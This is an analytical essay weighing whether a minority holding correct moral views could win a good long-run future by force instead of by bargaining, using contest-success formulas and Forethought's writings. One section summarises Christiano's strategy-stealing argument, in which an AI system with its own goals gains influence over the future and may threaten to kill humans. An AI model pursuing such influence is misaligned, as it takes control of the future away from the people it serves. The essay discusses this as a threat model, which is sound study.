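# Could people with the right moral views secure a good future by force?

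## The claim and the estimates needed to judge it

The hopeful view is that people with the right moral views could win power, by fighting if necessary, and then secure a good long-run future for humanity and its successors without bargaining with anyone. The usual objection is that being right about morality doesn't obviously help anyone win a fight. If that's correct, someone else will probably control a future decided by force alone, and people with the right views would do better to trade and compromise.

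Suppose a group is right about morality and holds a tenth of all power, meaning a tenth of the money, weapons and political influence. The other nine tenths belong to people who hold other moral views or don't care much about morality. They all face a decision that later people will be unable to change, for example about who will own everything beyond the solar system. Such an arrangement is called a lock-in. The group can fight for the other nine tenths, or it can take what its tenth will get it in a deal and leave the rest to the others. The tenth is arbitrary, so let s stand for the power share, the fraction of all power that a group holds before any fight or bargain.

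### What "correct" means, and what counts as force

People with very different theories of ethics can accept the phrase "right about morality". Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Econlib's *What Would Change My Mind* gives the example that the Holocaust would still have been wrong even if Nazi Germany had conquered the world and raised every later generation to admire it. For a realist, the correct moral view is the true one. Antirealists deny that there are such facts, but they still care how the future goes and can suspect that their present opinions would not survive much thought. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests that they can take "the correct view" to mean the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

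Winning doesn't make a view correct on either reading. But on the antirealist reading, whether a view is correct depends on who is judging, so two armies can each be right by their own standards, and each can claim to be the group with the tenth. A realist can reply that at least one of the armies is mistaken, but that doesn't help much if neither can tell which one is.

In a contest of force, the outcome depends on who can defeat or coerce whom. A group can win without fighting if no one dares to fight its army. The philosophy paper *Coercion* separates two ideas that go by that name, a serious wrong that one person does to another and something bad that a person suffers, such as unfreedom or subjection. The first affects whether the group may fight at all, and the second affects how good the future would be if the group won, since a world with many subjugated people may be worse by the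 victors' own correct standards.

In a moral trade, by contrast, people with different moral views make an exchange that each side thinks improves the world. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob starts recycling, and in exchange Annie stops littering. People in such a trade may be buying a moral public good, which is something that many of them want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it.

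A threat is a commitment to do something another party thinks is bad unless that party makes concessions. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, which he would not think after a trade. Threats are not always this easy to distinguish from trades. Courts recognise duress and punish blackmail, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note in a footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that existing law still leaves room for threats that destroy value. They suspect that an objective line would be very hard to draw.

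Finally, in a compromise, each side settles for part of what it wants instead of fighting for everything. Force still matters, though. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the result of any bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what would happen without an agreement. The terms that the group with a tenth can get therefore partly reflect how it would have done in a fight.

### Why it matters who wins

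This matters mainly if a good future is hard to reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay from Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is. They score futures on a scale where human extinction with no morally valuable successor is 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A mostly-great future scores at least 0.5 and a near-best one at least 0.9. The scores are defined by comparing futures with gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

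They claim that a mostly-great future is a narrow target, so that few of the likely futures are mostly great unless people aim for one. If that is false, something like the "common-sense utopia" they describe, with a hundred billion happy people free to live as they like on an unspoiled Earth, would capture most of the achievable value. Any halfway decent winner might deliver that, so the group with a tenth would have little to fight for.

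One reason to think the target is narrow is that a single mistake could ruin an otherwise good future. People might treat digital minds as property when those minds deserve better, or fill the galaxy with blissful machines when what matters is knowledge and friendship (or the reverse). Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as the product of several factors. Six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. With five factors drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand beats 0.48. The model makes the idea precise but gives little evidence for it, because multiplying guarantees that one bad factor is ruinous. Someone who thinks a future's merits partly make up for its faults would add the factors instead.

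The other reason is scale. Some moral views involve linear preferences, on which twice the resources are worth twice as much, without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. If the rest would otherwise go to no especially good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a society would have to fill the other galaxies and also put them to one of the best uses, because the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than nearly all the others.

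Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most moral views with easily satisfied preferences, which a small share of all resources almost fully meets, are also demanding. If a view caps the value of good things and counts bad things separately, then one part in 10²² of resources going to something bad can spoil the whole. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap avoids this problem, but it has the odd implication that one extra happy solar system could lift a universe evenly split between good and bad from worthless to near-best.

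Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their claim is not intuitively obvious, given how they define quantities of value. It implies that we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that sound wonderful. Plenty of people would rather have the guarantee, which gives them a reason to reject the claim that the target is narrow, and with it most of the reason for caring which decent side wins. The argument also covers only moral views that can rank every pair of prospects and that obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and some reasonable views do neither.

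If a good future is a narrow target, the outcome could be far better under the rule of people who fight for the right moral views than under anyone else's. But a near miss is worth little, so it would not be enough for their views to be roughly right.

### Three routes that involve no fighting

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three ways in which people might still reach a mostly-great future. The most optimistic is convergence, in which people who start with different moral views come to hold the same one and act on it. If most people with power would converge on the correct view, the group with a tenth has no need to fight, because the other nine tenths would come to share its view. Even a world dictator might come to hold the correct view, and a surprising number of readers of early drafts of the essay believed something like this.

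Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect people to converge on the correct moral view. If realism is true, the correct view may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it, or that people avoid learning it. If antirealism is true, nothing would lead people with different intuitions and ways of reflecting to the same detailed answer. Agreement on a broad theory would not be enough, because two people who both want as much happiness as possible could still disagree about which experiences are the happiest and which kinds of mind to build to have them.

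Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence, where some people come to the correct view, want to spend most of what they control on it, and trade with everyone else. These people could be a small minority, though the two don't go below one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. The group with a tenth is far above that minimum. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route if the target is narrow, but executed threats could destroy most of the value. And if only a handful of people hold power, there may be nobody among them with the correct view to make the trades.

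The future could also turn out mostly great without anyone aiming at the good. The world grew rich in a similar way, as bakers and brewers looked after their own interests. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a great future would come about like this. Wealth is useful to nearly everyone, so nearly everyone pursues it. But some of what would make a future great may benefit no one who is around to pursue it. For example, it may benefit people who will exist only if somebody else decides to create them. It would therefore be quite a coincidence if people hit a narrow target without aiming at it.

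### The argument against force

Moorhouse and MacAskill address the possibility that people with the right moral views could secure a good future by force in a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures*. *Convergence and Compromise* has no section on it. The footnote sets the possibility aside because they see no reason why people with the correct moral views would be "more likely to win a contest of force". It adds that in such cases, without trade and compromise, "the value of the future would seem low". They give no further explicit argument, so the reconstruction below fills in the missing steps.

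1. A mostly-great future is a narrow target.
2. When force alone settles who controls the future, the winners shape it by their own moral view, and the losers' view counts for little.
3. Holding the correct moral view does not make a group more likely to win.
4. The people who hold the correct view start with a minority of the power.
5. So when force alone settles the matter, the winners will probably hold some other view, and the future will probably be poor.

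Moorhouse and MacAskill state premise 3 and devote an essay to premise 1. They don't spell out premises 2 and 4 in the footnote, but the conclusion needs both. Without premise 4, for instance, the correct view might belong to a group with nine tenths of all power, which would probably win even if its view were wrong.

Premise 3 has a precedent in a distinction drawn by the blogger Scott Alexander, according to *Asymmetric Weapons*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong. Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for either side from weapons that favour one side. He put logical debate in the second class because, in ideal conditions, it is stronger in the hands of people who are right, and he denied that violence has this advantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a weaker claim in their footnote. They say that they see no reason for a connection between being right and winning,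 and they don't report looking for one.

The argument has a larger gap at the end, where it concludes that a future decided by force would be poor but doesn't show that it would be poorer than one decided by bargaining. MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, even counting the prospects for trade. A future decided by force could therefore be poor and still be better in expectation than a bargained one.

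Moorhouse and MacAskill come closer to the case for force when they ask whether someone who expects no convergence should simply seek power. They imagine a person with a billionth of all power who spends a lifetime increasing it a hundredfold, which raises the value of the future by about one part in a million of what total control would bring. If broad convergence is possible, they think, a life spent on improving humanity's chances could achieve more. But they admit in a footnote in Forethought's crosspost of the essay that the argument works only for people who are not already extremely powerful. The group with a tenth of all power clearly is, since a tenfold increase would give it total control.

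### Putting the choice in one line

To compare fighting with settling, it helps to write down what each is worth on the correct view, using the scale from 0 to 1 (with room below 0 for futures worse than extinction). Fighting is the better choice only if

p(1 − d)q + (1 − p)l > b

where the letters stand for these quantities:

- p, the odds of winning: the probability that the group with the correct view wins a contest of force.
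- d, the loss from fighting: the fraction of resources that the contest destroys or uses up.
- q, the quality of rule: the fraction of achievable value that the group, as unchecked victors, would realise from what it controls.
- l, the value after defeat: how good the future is if the group loses. It can be negative.
- b, the value of a bargain: how good the future is if the sides settle.

The left-hand side averages over victory and defeat. With probability p, the group wins, keeps the resources that survive the fighting and gets some fraction of their possible value. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what the other side does.

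Suppose that nothing is destroyed, that the victors rule perfectly and that defeat is exactly as bad as extinction. Then d is 0, q is 1, l is 0, and the whole condition shrinks to p > b. The group should prefer the fight only if its chance of winning is greater than the fraction of achievable value that a deal would bring. In general, as long as victory is worth more than defeat, the chance of winning has to exceed

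(b − l) / ((1 − d)q − l).

Destruction and bad government both raise the required chance of victory. A worse defeat also raises it, provided that victory would be better than the bargain. If (1 − d)q is smaller than b, even certain victory is worse than settling.

The formula is an aid to judgement, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. It leaves out the power share s, although a group with more power should expect both better odds in a fight and better terms in a deal. Multiplying by (1 − d) treats value as proportional to resources, which suits linear preferences but exaggerates the damage for easily satisfied ones. The term b has to include the chance that a deal breaks down or that somebody carries out a threat. Otherwise, the comparison overstates the value of peace relative to war.

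Even a correct answer to the sum would not settle whether it is permissible for the group to fight. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a person can hope for a gamble and still think it wrong to take, for instance because it imposes large risks on other people. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) makes a related complaint about an earlier book of MacAskill's, while discussing a race to lock in values that might lead someone to use military force. The reviewer grants MacAskill's good intentions but objects that MacAskill, or the movement around him, presumes to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from the living, let alone from future people. The same complaint could be made against a peaceful bargain that locks in its terms.

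## Estimating the odds that the right side wins

A real group's odds of winning depend on how many people hold the correct moral view and will act on it, how much power they have, and how reliably the more powerful side wins. Nobody knows any of these very well, but rough estimates are possible, and the mathematics connecting them is fairly simple.

### How many people start on the right side

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill make a guess about the starting share, on the assumption that the correct view has linear preferences and doesn't discount the future. If 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the time comes to bargain, they suggest, those people will be something like 10 in N of everyone with roughly linear preferences of any kind. One altruist in a hundred people would then mean one in ten among the people with linear preferences. (The rule can only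 work for small minorities. At N = 5 it gives 200 per cent.)

The hopeful part of the guess rests on the fact that hardly anyone today wants things on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons this may not last. Many more people might come to hold linear views after reflecting with the help of AI advisers more capable than any human. People might also become millions of times richer, run out of purchases that satisfy them quickly, and turn to whatever they want without limit, which could be entirely selfish. Someone might want as many blissful copies of himself as possible, or collect galaxies just to own them.

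Today's billionaires give away little of what their wealth could earn, which is not an encouraging precedent. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that. Altruists might still gain influence over time, since people who want to help future generations have a reason to save more and perhaps to have more children. But selfish people who care about their own distant future would save too, and the important decisions may come before anyone's savings have had time to grow.

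The figure of 10 in N suits a bargain better than a fight. People with easily satisfied preferences might trade away distant galaxies for very little, so in a bargain, people with linear preferences compete mainly with one another. But anyone with an army can affect the outcome of a fight, whether or not they want galaxies. Unless the people with easily satisfied preferences stay out of the fight, the altruists' odds start at 1 in N, adjusted for how rich and powerful they are compared with everyone else.

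Altruists also disagree with each other, and if only a narrow range of futures is good, only altruists who get the details right count as the right side. Suppose one person in a hundred is an altruist and a tenth of altruists settle on the correct view. Then one person in a thousand holds that view, and it seems generous to assume that this group has a tenth of all power.

### From power to odds

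Economists use much the same equations for wars, lawsuits, lobbying and elections. A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's effort into its probability of winning. The most common one, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, depends on the ratio of the efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes it for two sides as

p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)^m

where C₁ and C₂ are the efforts. If each side puts all its power into the fight, a group with power share s has odds of winning of

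p = s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive superior strength is. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, take a low m to mean a noisy contest. The outcome becomes a pure lottery as m approaches 0, and the stronger side becomes certain to win as m approaches infinity.

A group with a tenth of all power faces opponents nine times as strong, so the odds against it are 9^m to 1. It wins 10 per cent of the time at m = 1, about 1.2 per cent (1 in 82) at m = 2, and about 0.14 per cent (1 in 730) at m = 3. Its chance of winning exceeds its share of power only if m is below 1. At m = 0.5, for instance, it wins a quarter of the time.

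There is a good argument for m = 1 if the contest is a race to invent something decisive. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which each competitor pays for a number of independent experiments and the best result wins the whole prize. Each experiment is equally likely to produce the best result, so a group that runs a tenth of the experiments has a tenth of the chance of winning. Open battle may be very different. In Lanchester's equations of military combat, which Hirshleifer treats as the case where m is infinite, the stronger side is certain to win, where strength depends on both the size of a force and how well it fights. A group with a tenth of the forces would have no chance unless it were far better at fighting.

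Knowing m for real conflicts would help, but it is very hard to estimate. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers can't observe effort directly, so they use numbers of soldiers or casualties instead, and nobody knows how to add morale, intelligence or logistics to the total. How hard people try also depends on how the contest is going. When Jia fitted contest functions to professional basketball results, Jia discarded every game with a lead of 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches rest their best players once a game is settled. The economist Sung-Ha Hwang tested several formulas on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and reported no consensus about which type of formula is more plausible.

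Hirshleifer's own alternative uses the difference between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where k plays the part of m. With efforts of 10 and 90 and k = 0.04, one of the values he uses for illustration, the weaker side has about a 4 per cent chance. It would have some chance even if it did nothing. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula fits a uniform battlefield where everyone is well informed, and the difference formula fits wars with places to hide, poor information and tired victors.

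The choice of formula affects whether the two sides can stay at peace. With the ratio formula, they can't both remain unarmed, because the first to spend anything at all takes the whole prize. With the difference formula, they sometimes can. Hirshleifer also notes that p can stand for a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it. Someone with linear preferences values a certain tenth of the prize as much as a one-in-ten chance of all of it, while someone with easily satisfied preferences much prefers the certain tenth.

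### Many rivals and repeated fights

The other nine tenths hold many different moral views, so they might fight separately rather than as one army, as assumed so far. Tullock's formula extends to any number of contestants. Each one's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power m, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts, each raised to the power m. If N contestants are equal, each has a 1/N chance, whatever m is. So if a hundred moral views have equal power behind them and one is correct, the correct view has a 1 per cent chance of winning.

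When the rivals are unequal, a lot depends on how they divide. These are the odds for a group with a tenth of all power:

| m | The rest fight as one | Two equal blocs | Nine equal groups | Ninety equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 10% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.55% | 10% | 92% |

When strength is decisive, the largest group has the advantage, and a tenth of the total is enough to be the largest if everyone else is split into small groups. The odds in the last column are probably too high. The formula assumes that the contest between any two parties doesn't depend on what third parties do, and Jia and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption fails in many real contests. If one group tried to take everything, ninety smaller ones would have a strong reason to form an alliance.

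If m is 1 and the winner absorbs the loser's power, fighting rivals one at a time doesn't change a group's odds of overall victory. Against nine equal rivals, a group with a tenth of the power wins its first fight with probability 1/2, the next with probability 2/3, and so on up to 9/10. The product is 1/10, the group's starting share. At m = 2, each victory makes the next one much easier, and the group's chance of beating all nine rises to about 30 per cent. But that assumes the rivals wait to be attacked. If all ten groups try the same strategy, they can't all have a 30 per cent chance.

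The winners may also have to defend their victory. A ruler who survives each challenge with probability 0.9 has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty. So p has to be the chance of winning and then keeping control until the lock-in, which may be much lower than the chance of winning the first war.

### What the fight uses up

The same formulas give a first estimate of the loss from fighting. Suppose n equal contestants compete for a prize worth V, with m = 1, and each decides how much to spend. Hirshleifer defines a contestant's profit as the value of the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the spending. If contestant i spends xᵢ and everyone together spends X, the expected profit is

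V·xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

One more unit of spending adds V(X − xᵢ)/X² to the first term and costs 1, so the contestant stops when V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. Because the contestants are alike, each spends X/n. Putting that into the equation gives

X = V(n − 1)/n.

Two contestants therefore use up resources worth half the prize between them, and ten use up resources worth nine tenths of it. Each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of winning but uses up resources worth 9 per cent of the prize, so its expected net gain is 1 per cent of the prize. If they had divided the prize equally without a contest, each would have received 10 per cent.

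Lopsided fights should waste less than even ones. If two contestants value the prize equally but one uses its resources so much less effectively that it wins only a tenth of the time, the same calculation has them use up 18 per cent of the prize's value between them instead of half. But Mehlum and Moene (2006), in *Fighting Against the Odds*, show that this result can reverse when today's winner gains an advantage in the next fight, for example by taking control of the army and police. Each side is then also fighting for future victories, and lopsided fights can be long and severe. A lock-in is the most extreme advantage of this kind, since the winner never has to fight again.

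It would be a mistake, though, to put (n − 1)/n straight into the formula for d, because the derivation assumes that contestants can spend as much as they like. If the prize is 20 billion galaxies and the fight takes place on Earth, nobody can spend more than a tiny fraction of what is at stake. Each side would spend everything it has, so the odds would again depend on s and m, and the spending itself would use up almost none of the prize. In that case d is large only if the fighting damages the future directly, for instance by killing the people who would have settled the galaxies, or if the arms race continues after the galaxies have been settled.

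### Why the weaker side sometimes gains

When strength is decisive, all-out war is the worst case for a small group. But Hirshleifer (1991) points out in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle.

In a simple model, each side divides its power between producing and fighting, and the two sides then fight over everything they have produced. The group with a tenth of the power does best to put all of it into fighting, since it could produce very little compared with what it might take. At m = 1, the stronger side's best reply is to fight with about 22 per cent of all power and produce with the rest of its own, because power used for fighting reduces the output to be won. The group then has a 32 per cent chance of winning. About 68 per cent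 of the original total survives as output, so in expectation the group gets nearly 22 per cent of that total, more than twice what it began with.

At m = 2 the weaker side's chance falls to about 17 per cent. At m = 3 it is 10 per cent, the same as its starting share, and at any higher m the stronger side's chance exceeds its own starting share. This agrees with Hirshleifer's condition that the richer side extends its lead only when conflict is decisive enough.

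This is the most encouraging result for the group with a tenth, but it depends on the stronger side having better uses for its power than fighting. Stronger sides often do, which is why small countries and guerrilla armies sometimes get their way. In a fight over who controls the whole future, however, the majority has no better use for its power, and it would be foolish to send only a quarter of its forces when it stands to lose everything for good.

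The majority might also hold back because it doesn't much want the prize. In one example in Hirshleifer's earlier paper, which uses the difference formula, one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The second player does best by not fighting, and the first takes 93 per cent. So a small group that cares about distant galaxies could beat a much larger one that is indifferent to them. But people who won't fight for the galaxies would presumably also trade them away for little, so this is a poor argument for starting a war. A group that wants the galaxies for something worthless would also have the same advantage.

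### Whether the good can copy the bad

Tullock's formula assumes premise 3. If two contestants swap efforts, they also swap their chances of winning, so those chances don't depend on who the contestants are or what they believe. The formula follows from this symmetry and a few other conditions, including that doubling everyone's effort leaves the odds unchanged. This derivation gives no reason to think that real struggles are symmetrical.

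Work on the safety of advanced AI includes an argument for symmetry named after strategy-stealing in game theory. In a game like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the idea to a world where humans control 99 per cent of resources and an AI system with its own goals controls 1 per cent. The assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The humans' influence must be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it. If the assumption holds, the humans could divide into 99 groups that each do as well as the AI, and together they should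 expect to get 99 per cent of the influence.

The same reasoning applies to people with correct and incorrect moral views. Whatever future they want, both groups first need money, weapons, allies and information, and each can learn from how the other gets them. To a first approximation, then, values don't affect who wins, and each group should expect to keep its starting share of power.

Even so, strategy-stealing is more reassuring for a majority than for a minority. A group with a tenth of the resources can copy what any other group of its size does, but it can't copy what the other nine tenths do together. If the rest unite and greater strength decides the outcome, the group will end up with less than its share even if it makes no mistakes.

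Christiano recognises many ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to make an AI system serve them. If they can build systems that gain influence, but not on their behalf, they can't usefully copy a rival AI's strategy. Some strategies also depend on who uses them. An AI might threaten to kill humans, who are more fragile than it is and so may have no equally frightening threat to make in return. It may also be hard to turn a plan for reaching one fixed goal into a plan for gaining influence that people can use for anything.

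People may also fail to compete for the distant future. They might care too little about it, or hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In the comments on the essay, Christiano argues that people who care less about the long term may lose some influence once, but that this doesn't otherwise change the basic strategy. Another commenter, Wei Dai, thinks this is too glib. If people would care much more about the long term after reflection, they could lose much of the universe's potential value through even a single loss of influence. Dai also doubts that people can copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand. Christiano answers that they could give an AI broader instructions, such as to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it.

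In a struggle between human groups, many of these problems affect both sides. If no one knows how to make AI reliable, neither side can count on an army of AI systems, and people on both sides are easy to kill. The differences that matter here are those correlated with a group's values, such as patience or a refusal to make certain threats, and it isn't obvious in advance which side they favor.

### The odds before any evidence about goodness

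Without such evidence, the natural default is p = s, meaning that the group's chance of winning equals its share of power. For the group with a tenth of all power, that is 10 per cent. Someone who expects the rest to unite should go lower. Giving equal weight to m = 1, 2 and 3, for example, gives just under 4 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that m is 1. Someone who expects the rest to hold back or quarrel among themselves could reasonably go as high as 30 per cent. If the holders of the correct view have only a thousandth of all power, the default is 0.1 per cent, and their chance against a united majority at m = 2 is about one in a million.

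Premise 4 assumes the group is small, and that is the main reason a group with a tenth of all power does badly. With six tenths, it would have a 77 per cent chance of winning at m = 3, even with no help from its moral views. At p = s, if a group with a tenth has linear preferences and could use its share well in peace, it also gains nothing on average from fighting, unless the world would somehow be better after its defeat than if it had left the others alone.

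Being right could change this only by making the group's power go much further than its rivals'. Jia and colleagues give a formula for contests in which one side gets more out of the same effort, as the side arguing for the truth may do in court. Applied here, it multiplies the group's s^m by an edge a:

p = a·s^m / (a·s^m + (1 − s)^m).

An edge of 2 would raise the group's chance of winning from 10 to 18 per cent at m = 1, but only from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent at m = 2. The group would need an edge of 9 at m = 1, 81 at m = 2 and 729 at m = 3 to have an even chance against a united nine tenths.

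## Checking whether good values help or hinder in competition

The moral views of the group with a tenth of all power could help it fight better, or could make its power grow faster than everyone else's, so that it has more than a tenth when the fight comes. They could also make it fight worse and grow more slowly. The most optimistic argument is about growth.

### Why patience might win

Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such, because altruists have the same reasons as egoists to gather resources and resist rivals. Many people who think about the long-run future imagine a Darwinian struggle in which ruthless people and organisations replace kind ones, which Christiano thinks is mostly a mistake. His 2019 essay on strategy-stealing makes a similar argument.

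If that's right, it is puzzling that living things are mostly selfish. Christiano argues that animals can't plan backwards from a distant goal, so they could only evolve more direct urges to survive and multiply. Similarly, a human organisation that loves growth for its own sake expands easily, while one that wants to grow only to do good struggles to expand without compromising its values. People are also bad at passing on their values. Children disagree with their parents, and a foundation that keeps hiring drifts towards its new staff's views. Christiano expects these problems to fade if people learn to build machines that plan over long periods and share their makers' values.

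Selection would then favour patience. People who care what the government will look like in a century will save more, perhaps have more children, and use their political influence to shape that future government, while others use theirs to win today. Christiano concludes that the most influential values in a thousand years will be those of people who now care about what happens that far ahead.

Patient people don't necessarily want good things, so Christiano also has to guess what they want. He expects humanity's long-term preferences to resemble the moral opinions people already profess. Judged by his own values, he thinks they are worse by a factor of perhaps 10, but probably not 1,000. On the scale from 0 to 1, a factor of 10 could mean a future worth 0.1, well short of mostly great. His guess also assumes that people with different long-term preferences bargain successfully. So even if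 Christiano is right, a patient minority has more reason to put off a fight than to start one.

Selection for patience also takes time. Suppose the power of patient people grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, because they reinvest more of what they earn. After T years, the ratio of their power to everyone else's has grown by a factor of e^(0.02T). A group that starts with a tenth of all power has half when that factor reaches 9, which takes 110 years. After 20 years, it has only 14 per cent. If the lock-in comes within a few decades, this selection will hardly have changed s.

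Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out in their essay for Forethought that people can be "morally motivated, extremely patient, and totally misguided". They allow that it may be right to discount future value, in which case selection for patience would work against the correct view.

### Patient fanatics

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, answers Christiano premise by premise. The paper appears on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering. Crawford borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation, to track how a group's share of the population changes:

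dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of group i, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads its values, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average. Consider a population with only two groups, patient people with good values and impatient people. If the patient group always spreads faster, its share approaches 100 per cent, however small it was at first.

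A group that spreads faster than the rest may still take a while to grow. Crawford claims that a group that starts at 1 per cent and spreads 10 per cent faster than the rest each year will reach 5 per cent within 7 years. The equation gives 16 or 17 years, and the group would be at only 2 per cent after 7.

The result changes when the population also includes fanatics, Crawford's term for people such as Nazis and religious extremists, who care strongly about the future but have very different goals for it. Suppose people with good values start at 1 per cent of the population and have a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and have a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The good group's share climbs to just over 20 per cent after about eight steps, by which time the fanatics already have half. By step 20, the good group is back to about 1 per cent. Its patience gave it an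 advantage over impatient people but not over the fanatics, who were just as patient and spread faster.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else for ever, and an appendix gives an example that favours the good group. The good group starts with 5 per cent of the population and spreads at a steady rate of 1.5. The rest of the population is split among ten fanatical groups, which take turns spreading at 2 for one step and spread at 0.8 for the other nine. Each fanatical group therefore averages only 0.92, and by the end of one round the good group has about 95 per cent of the population. But after the first step, the fanatical group whose turn it is has 25 per cent and the good group has 8. If the lock-in happened then, the good group's better average would not help it.

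History seems closer to this second example. Crawford cites the Crusades and Inquisitions, Nazism in the 1930s and 1940s, and Maoism in the 1960s and 1970s as cases of fanatical ideas spreading quickly. It is some comfort that Nazism and Maoism both lost most of their power within a few decades. But Crawford thinks fanatics recruit best in times of fear and uncertainty, and a struggle over the whole future would probably be such a time.

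### Trust, allies and scruples

People with good values might still get more out of each supporter. Crawford suggests that they are better at working out what is true and more willing to compromise and cooperate. But fanatical groups offer their members identity, purpose and belonging, and often inspire strong loyalty in return. People who trust their comrades probably fight better whatever their cause, so trust within a group gives little advantage to the side that is right.

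Trust between groups is more promising. Suppose a group with a tenth of all power has a reputation for keeping its word, and it persuades others who hold a further fifth to join it. At m = 2, the alliance has about a 16 per cent chance against the remaining seven tenths, compared with 1.2 per cent for the group on its own. But the allies would be foolish to help a group that plans to take everything for itself, so the group can get this advantage only by compromising and agreeing to share the victory.

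A just cause can also gain support from the people it would help. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill credit much of past moral progress to groups that advocated for themselves through protests, strikes and political movements. A cause that would benefit only its leaders has no such supporters. But this advantage is weakest on some of the questions that may matter most in the long run, because chickens can't organise, people who never come into existence can't protest, and engineers could design digital minds that never object to servitude.

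Scruples probably make it harder for people with good values to compete. Crawford gives three reasons why patient people with good values would hesitate to take radical or irreversible action. They care about how much is at stake, know they can't predict the consequences very well, and suspect their moral views would change if they thought for longer. Someone who wants a quick gain has none of these worries and may still shape the distant future by accident. Moorhouse and MacAskill write in their Forethought essay that people with the correct view may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

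Suppose scruples rule out half of what the group could otherwise do with its power. It then fights as if it had a twentieth of all power against nine tenths. At m = 1, its chance of winning falls from 10 per cent to about 5, and at m = 2 it falls from 1.2 per cent to 0.3. The loss could be smaller, because a group that never lies may find it easier to make alliances, and because a group willing to fight a war for control of the whole future has already overcome some fairly large scruples.

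### Doing good later

Even if scruples didn't hold it back, a good group might fall behind because it spends resources on the things it cares about, while its rivals spend everything on gaining more resources. Carl Shulman has argued that this handicap would be tiny in a race to settle space, because altruists can put off altruistic spending until the race is over.

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. One wants to create happy people, and the other only wants to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes at each star they reach. The first civilisation can send its probes at nearly top speed to the most distant reachable galaxies and start creating happy people only once they arrive.

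The probes have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. But any probe already needs an enormous store of maps and engineering knowledge, so the instructions might add only one part in a billion to its data and slow it down by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorites and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

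The argument depends on a limit to how far anyone can go. In our universe, distant galaxies are receding too fast to reach, so the race ends before a speed advantage of one part in a trillion matters. If there were always more galaxies to claim, that advantage would add up, and the faster probes would eventually get nearly everything. The argument also requires the instructions to survive billions of years of copying. Shulman expects them to, because computers can compare copies and correct errors in a way that living things can't.

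If Shulman is right, good values are almost no handicap in a race, but they don't help either. Two equally strong civilisations would each get about half of the universe, and a group with a tenth of the probes would get about a tenth. The argument is also weaker for a war over places that people already occupy. A side that has to defend what it holds must keep putting resources into weapons after the race is over, and it may have to put off its good works for as long as the threat lasts.

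### Rivals who like the fight

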